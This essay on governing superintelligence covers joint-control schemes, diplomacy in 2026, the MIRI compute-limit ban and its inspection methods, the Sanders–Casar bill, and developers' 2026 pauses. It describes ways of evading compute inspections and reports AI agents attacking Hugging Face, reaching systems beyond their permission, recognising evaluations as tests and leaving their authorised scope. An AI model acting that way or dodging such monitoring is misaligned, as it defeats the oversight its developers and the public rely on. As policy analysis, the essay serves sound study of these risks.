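
### Three ways to share control

If leading the race and threatening rivals are both risky, states could try to build or supervise superintelligence together. Three designs differ in who would own the projects. An inspection agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would supervise projects that belong to others. A joint laboratory would replace those projects with one that governments own together. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes leaving the work to companies but letting people and governments around the world own shares in them.

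| | Inspection agency | Joint laboratory | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Companies or states, within agreed limits | One laboratory owned by member states | One or more companies, under the law of the host country |
| Who can veto | The agency can object, but powerful states may be able to block enforcement | Member states, according to the laboratory's voting rules | The host government, and shareholders with enough votes |
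| What happens to defectors | The agency reports them, and other states decide on penalties | States have to find and close any rival project | No special penalty, but defectors have less reason to race if they own shares |

In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested an international agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Of the proposals for joint control, this would need the least change, because existing companies could keep operating below the agreed limits. Its weakness is enforcement. When inspectors find a violation, the IAEA can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. An AI agency with the same arrangement could act against most countries, but not against the United States or China, which are permanent members and home to most of the leading developers. An agency that could stop a training run on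 its own authority would be stronger, but those two countries are the least likely to accept it.

A joint laboratory deals with the race more directly. In the model, merging teams is the most useful way to reduce their number, and a single team with no rivals has no reason to cut back on safety. The idea of joint control goes back to 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Under the version that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The plan failed because the Soviet Union objected to giving up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while the Americans wanted to keep them until the system was working.

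The founders of a joint laboratory for superintelligence would likewise have to persuade the leading country to give up its lead. Members would then have to choose a voting rule. If each had a veto, one government could stop the work for reasons unrelated to safety, but under majority voting, the majority might build a superintelligence against the minority's wishes. The laboratory would also need a ban on serious work elsewhere. A looser version would copy CERN, the European physics laboratory, which pools money and scientists but has no monopoly. This would be much easier to agree on, but the laboratory would be one more competitor unless the others closed.

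Bostrom's proposal requires the least from governments. Companies, stock markets and shareholder votes already exist, and a foreign pension fund can buy shares without waiting for a treaty. The host government would set safety rules for the companies and promise not to seize foreigners' shares. Bostrom presents this arrangement as one that might be achievable in time and more inclusive than a national project, though he doesn't claim it is ideal.

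Wide ownership reduces enmity, the e in the race model, because a country that owns part of the leading company gains when the company succeeds. If this cut e from 1 to 0.5, a leader that was 0.2 ahead could double its safety level, though there would still be a 60% chance of disaster. But a share of the profits may not reduce enmity by that much. Dividends for its citizens will not make a government that fears military domination feel safer, especially if the host government could stop the payments. The United States also screens foreign investment for security risks and might not let Chinese investors buy a meaningful stake. Foreign shareholders as a group could influence a company's board, but they could not overrule its host government.

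The proposals can be combined. For example, an agency could inspect a company with shareholders in a hundred countries. But none of them solves the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence. A joint laboratory that built one without knowing how to align it would lose control just as a company would. This is why some researchers have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building one.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

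Inspectors could count the advanced chips that a developer needs in large numbers to train an AI model, much as they can weigh nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it. The chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, since the model itself is a file that a thief can copy.

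Controls on chips may work only temporarily. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a task that took 100,000 chips would take about 100 after ten years. The limits on chips would therefore have to become stricter as algorithms improved.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, while bombs typically use uranium enriched to around 90%, so an inspector can tell from the material roughly what it is for. The same AI model might both search for new drugs and design its successor. Private companies own the leading AI models, while in 1946 governments controlled almost everything that mattered about the bomb.

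A treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not help much with loss of control. Under that treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and most others promised not to acquire any. A similar treaty could keep terrorists and most governments from acquiring superintelligence, but a single superintelligence in a permitted country could still escape everyone's control.

AI should be easier to deal with than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a state that loses control of a superintelligence is itself a victim. No government wants its rival to have such an accident, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing one. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. They think collaboration on AI safety research might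 succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. The main difficulty is that methods for making a model follow instructions also tend to make it more useful, so a government may hesitate to give them to a competitor.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that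 the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the endorsers.

More than 30 leaders had signed the statement by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. They asked UN members to consider whether a new body should write common standards, make it possible to check compliance and convene governments once AI reached certain levels of capability. The summary overstates this as endorsing the creation of an international AI agency. The signatories didn't specify those levels, and the statement isn't binding. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have made a more definite request. They want a country to ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission to draft a treaty setting up an AI safety agency.

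On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei warned AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. The three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules, replied that every country should immediately license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement.

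A briefing does not commit the Security Council to any action, and the United States could veto any binding resolution. The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. At home he has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House the following week.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. He and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the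 talks aren't necessarily about systems far beyond human ability.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, warned against illusions about the differences between the US and China. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command.

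Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as saying that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue.

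The agreement goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both sides keep to it, one of the routes to war that worry Rendall and colleagues would become less likely. But neither side has explained how the other could check compliance. An army can claim that a human approved a strike even if that person only pressed a button seconds after a machine recommended it.

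The incident channel could also be useful. If a Chinese data centre failed during a tense week, Beijing could ask whether Washington was responsible before deciding how to respond. But like the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel does not limit what either side builds. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Disputes over chip exports continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

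Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December and wants to use it for a broader agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the prime minister had offered Britain as an honest broker in September. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists the compact's four principles: people should be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

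Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The institute said it was highly uncertain, but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also warned that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). The institute plans to propose international technical standards before the Miami summit, which would give negotiators something more precise to discuss than four principles.

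Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is putting an international agreement on AI ahead of a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This is risky because the agreement might never be reached. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says that a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions described the plan as something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what form the agreement would take, and Britain will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

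A coalition without the two main powers would still have some influence. LaForge and Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members agree on clear limits for frontier AI in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. To sell AI in these countries' combined markets, companies would have to test their models before deployment and accept independent audits. Some of these countries also have some control over the supply of chips. The Netherlands, which signed the September call, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

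Companies might respond by withholding their products, as Meta did with an AI model in 2024 because of the EU's regulations. The larger problem is that conditions on sales apply only to what a company sells. A developer could use a model to build its successors for months without offering it to anyone, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing an internal evaluation. To apply its conditions to such systems, the coalition would need the cooperation of the government where the developer works, or would have to threaten to cut off something the developer needs, such as new chips.

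## Prohibiting superintelligence

A ban on building superintelligence would cover systems that developers use only internally, unlike conditions on sales. It also wouldn't depend on solving the control problem, because there would be no superintelligence to control. But a ban needs a definition of superintelligence that inspectors can apply, and it has to be effective in every country that could build such a system.

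### Permanent, conditional and fixed-length bans

Proposals differ on whether and how the ban would end. A permanent ban has no provision for ending it, though a legislature that passed one could later repeal it. A conditional ban lasts until somebody decides that certain conditions hold. A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, whatever has happened by then.

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading developers did. A short pause is easy to understand, but the danger may not have passed when it ends, and developers can spend the time buying chips. If a developer's stock of chips quadrupled every year, its first training run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as its last one before the pause. *A Narrow Path* (2024),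 by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, proposes a much longer period of 20 years.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders cited both of the institute's appeals in a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

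The Statement requires both conditions, so neither scientists nor the public could lift the ban over the other's objections. The Statement doesn't explain who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists. There isn't one now, by any ordinary meaning of the word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

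Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. Alignment researchers might need years of proven success and general agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. They think this may take decades, so their conditional ban could outlast Miotti's fixed one. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have a reason to declare vague conditions met.

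### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would cause human extinction. The MIRI team's draft agreement tries to specify what preventing this would take. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which could later admit other states.

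The draft limits training compute, so it doesn't require anyone to recognise a superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need neither.

A developer of a standard language model can estimate where a training run falls by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens (fragments of text), and then by six, a common rule of thumb for the number of operations each parameter needs per token.

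| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Free |
| 8 billion | 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Monitored |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model would have to apply before starting. Inspectors would check that the run used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. The run could finish in three days on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

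These limits are low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, as an example of a model slightly above the limit, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones of that size. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more powerful by the time an agreement took effect. The ban would stop nearly all frontier development, including work on AGI that could automate AI research.

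A separate limit on hardware would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to perform 10^24. A small company could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without anyone noticing, but a forbidden run would take far too long.

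### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms would weaken the draft's limits on computing, as they would any controls on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 after a little over four years. Enforcing the limits would eventually require inspectors to monitor home computers.

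Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A future jump might come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that limits on computing would never affect it.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable and research that would undermine the inspections. It exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a ban on superintelligence would fail without such restrictions. They think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

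This seems the weakest part of the draft. Sixteen chips are enough to test many new ideas on small models, and a researcher can work out others on paper. The draft cites existing government restrictions on nuclear research, but that precedent is mixed. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. However, a secret method becomes much more dangerous once somebody can use it on a large scale, and that would still require chips.

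### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Verification would start with finding the chips. New chips would be easier to find because only a handful of companies make them, and inspectors could record each one as it left the factory. To find chips already in use, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party finds suspicious.

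Some proposals would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 1% could still perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month.

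Next, inspectors would check how the chips they had found were being used, because running an existing model would be legal but training a new one might not be. The draft initially gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might report how they are used, which would reduce the need for visits. These mechanisms are at an early stage, and owners of undiscovered chips could decline to install them.

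In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested how inspectors might check a training run without watching all of it. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched the copies. They could check a random sample of chips. If a developer used 5% of a data centre's chips for a secret run, and a check always exposed a chip that took part, checking 100 chips would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one.

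### Ways to evade inspection

A developer could hide a data centre, but this is difficult on a large scale because 100,000 H100s with their cooling and other equipment draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. If the developer split the chips across fifty sites of 2,000, each site would draw less than 3 megawatts and look much more like an ordinary factory.

A developer could get around the limit of 16 chips per site by splitting a run into even smaller pieces. A hundred legal sites could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if the connections between them caused no delay. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but training across distant sites already works. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well within the monitored range. The draft would still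 make an unapproved run illegal, because its limits apply to the whole run, but inspectors who looked only for large groups of chips would miss it.

Developers might also disguise training as ordinary use, because a model attempting tasks in reinforcement learning can look to an inspector like one answering customers' questions. A state that doubted it could hide its training might instead withdraw from the agreement and train openly. With a million H100s, it could perform 10^27 operations in a month, leaving other governments very little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give those governments a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end most of the benefits of existing AI.

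### Penalties and adoption in stages

Penalties under the draft would start with diplomatic pressure and move to economic sanctions and visa bans. States outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a state still tried to build a superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project. This might mean the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, with the same danger of starting a war. An agreement would at least give states a common rule and a chance to inspect before they attacked.

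Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel between the United States and China looks like such a measure, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a ban.

Waiting could make a more intrusive agreement necessary. The draft controls training much more tightly than it controls the use of existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that this will be inadequate once a model can do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to police what people do with existing models. METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize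 today's AI* (2026). The draft that Scher and colleagues considered technically sufficient in 2025 may already need stricter terms.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced legislation in Congress on 23 September 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

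During September, the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of what it would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published when they announced the bill, defined superintelligence as AI that matched or exceeded people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. That would have included AGI and perhaps some existing models. The announcement that accompanied the bill's introduction, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government.

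The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives other examples, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

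The new department would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write major rules, so a pause that depends on a department that doesn't exist yet could last a long time.

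People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means dissolving the company and cancelling its charter. Reckless violations would also be crimes, so a developer could be guilty without intending to build a banned system.

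*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a verifiable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to the larger bill's language, so the narrower bill may have the same definition problems.

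### Hard cases for a legal definition

A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't plan a holiday isn't a superintelligence under the sponsors' later definition, because it doesn't exceed people in most domains. But this depends on how a court counts domains. If number theory, geometry and statistics count as three domains and medicine as only one, the system gets closer to exceeding people in a majority. It might still be illegal as a precursor, because better mathematics can greatly accelerate AI research.

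A court would also have to decide which humans the system must exceed. Current models outperform an average adult on many written tasks, including translation and legal questions, but they don't outperform the best specialist in every field. A definition based on the average person could ban products that millions of people use, while one based on the best person in each field wouldn't take effect until much later. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI much smarter than people at *all* cognitive tasks. This legal test would be too easy to escape, since a developer would need to find only one task at which the system failed.

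Many ordinary agents working together are harder to classify. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that programs about as well as a competent engineer. No copy is a superintelligence, but together they might redesign a large piece of software overnight. If the law applies to each copy separately, a developer can run more copies to do more without breaking it. If the law applies to the copies together, regulators have to determine where one system ends and another begins. Agents belonging to hundreds of customers might cooperate without any customer knowing, and it isn't clear who would then have developed the superintelligence. The part of the definition about disempowering humanity handles this better because it concerns what a system can do, not how its abilities compare with a person's. The MIRI draft's limits on training would not stop a developer from running more copies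 of a legal model.

A model can also become illegal after release. Its developer might test it thoroughly and find nothing illegal, but six months later a customer might connect it to new tools and discover that it can automate AI research. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it. If thousands of people have downloaded it, all of them might possess a banned system, though recklessness generally requires that a person knew of the risk and ignored it. The sponsors' first definition partly covered this case by including systems that were easy to modify, but it also made developers responsible for whatever strangers might do. A better rule might require people to report and disable a system once they have good evidence that it has become illegal.

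The bill lists precursors in an attempt to avoid these puzzles by acting before anyone has built a superintelligence. Reason objects that the list would outlaw existing AI, since the sponsors say that current models can automate research. The sponsors might welcome this, because they want frontier development to stop. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and a ban on anything with the capacity to deceive humans could be very broad, arguably covering a chatbot that can bluff at poker. To make the clause workable, Congress would need to set a level of ability and a test for it, such as whether a model can complete a certain research project without help.

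A limit on training compute avoids most of these puzzles, but it bans many harmless models and allows dangerous ones that need little training. Legislators could combine the two approaches, using compute to decide which models must be tested and capability to decide which are illegal.

### Is a ban desirable, and could it work?

Miotti argues for a ban because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and companies are trying to build one anyway. He and his co-authors would block the routes to it, for example by forbidding AI that improves other AI, AI that can escape its operators' restrictions, and AI whose abilities nobody can predict before it runs. Twenty years without superintelligence would give governments time to build institutions that can handle it. Miotti needs to show only that control is unproven and that the loss could be permanent, not that disaster is certain.

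Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would soon take its place, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He has since asked for slower development, but not an end to it. He also thinks a ban would sacrifice a great deal. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

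This disagreement depends on the size of the risk, how much a delay would reduce it, and the benefits lost by waiting. For a rough calculation, suppose, generously, that superintelligence would immediately prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, but that building it now carried a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss would be 800 million lives, or about 13 years of deaths. Removing the risk would therefore justify a delay of up to 13 years, while halving it would justify about seven. If the risk were 1%, removing it would justify little more than a year. A longer ban would be justified if superintelligence had smaller benefits or if the calculation included future generations. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable whatever the benefits, since governments guard against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

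They also expect people to keep many of the benefits of AI, because existing models and narrow applications would remain legal. The boundary could still restrict useful science. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train in 2024, so a similar project would need one of the draft's exceptions. Some of the benefits Amodei hopes for might also depend on more general systems than the exceptions would allow.

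Another objection is that the ban would increase the power of the state. Governments would monitor data centres and track researchers, and a ruler could abuse both powers. Scher and colleagues reply that an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people permanent control over everyone, which would be far worse. Their own doubt that anyone could align a superintelligence soon weakens this reply, because one that nobody controlled wouldn't give its makers lasting power. The surveillance, by contrast, would begin immediately. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would limit the abuse, and at first the monitoring would affect few people. The objection would be much stronger if research restrictions failed and governments had to inspect home computers.

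Amodei's point about authoritarian states is strongest against a ban in only one country. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American ban would take effect whether or not other countries joined. It might prevent an accident in an American laboratory but only briefly delay superintelligence.

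An agreement that included China would answer much of this objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two powers to persuade most other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to pressure the rest. This is plausible for states that must import their chips, but much less so for a nuclear-armed state that already had enough chips and was determined to continue.

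Neither the United States nor China has shown that it wants such an agreement. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and talks with China have produced no limits on training. Scher and colleagues believe this would change if leaders understood the danger. But a leader who understood it could still fear a rival's secret project more than an accident at home. The draft agreement's inspections are meant to reduce that fear, but nobody has yet tested them between rivals.

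## Slowing development and setting capability limits

Several leading developers now favour a position between a ban and an unrestricted race, in which development continues but a developer takes each step only after producing evidence that people could control the result. Supporters of this position have to say what counts as a step, how much evidence is enough and who judges it, but they can leave open for now whether anyone could ever build a superintelligence safely.

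### If capability X, then safeguard Y

The usual rule is that if a model reaches capability X, safeguard Y must exist first. X might be the ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. Y might be a filter that blocks such requests, plus enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model. The developer tests each new model for X. Work carries on as usual unless the model has X, in which case the developer holds it back until Y is working.

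Under an if-then rule, a developer must have safeguard Y in place if a model reaches capability X. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on this rule, because it requires little of developers until a model reaches X. But if Y takes nine months to build and testing reveals that a model will reach X only four months in advance, the developer has to stop for five months or go ahead without Y. So the rule has little force unless the developer has promised to stop.

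Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

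Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that Astra had recognised about half of their tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway, with safeguards against its use for hacking. A rule that requires safeguards against a known danger would allow this release, but a rule that requires evidence of safety would not. The difference between the two rules grows as tests become less informative.

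Both companies have also given themselves ways out of their commitments. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would stop for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies mainly on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

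Anthropic's new policy no longer requires it to stop development when rivals are close in capability. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues offers a reasonable argument for this change, because a careful leader that drops back can leave the race to two reckless rivals. But the model also predicts that developers neglect safety most when they are close in capability.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after their agents had attacked or reached systems they weren't supposed to touch. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The dates for Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, come from a post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

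| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident of extra safeguards |
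| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

Anthropic's November delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more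 than 100 other employees are to follow. Smaller research runs continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

These were real sacrifices, and they show that a company can stop without having pledged to. But each time, the company itself decided when to stop and what would be good enough to start again.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. In June he wanted mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

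His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how things go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

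This is a good answer to people who ask what a delay is for, but it could also justify waiting too long to slow down. The models of 2028 will presumably be even more informative than those of 2026, so somebody could always argue for building one more generation first. The argument needs a point at which the danger of the next model outweighs what people would learn from it, and nobody can yet judge that risk very precisely.

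The September essay has a plan in three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its offices, staff and systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

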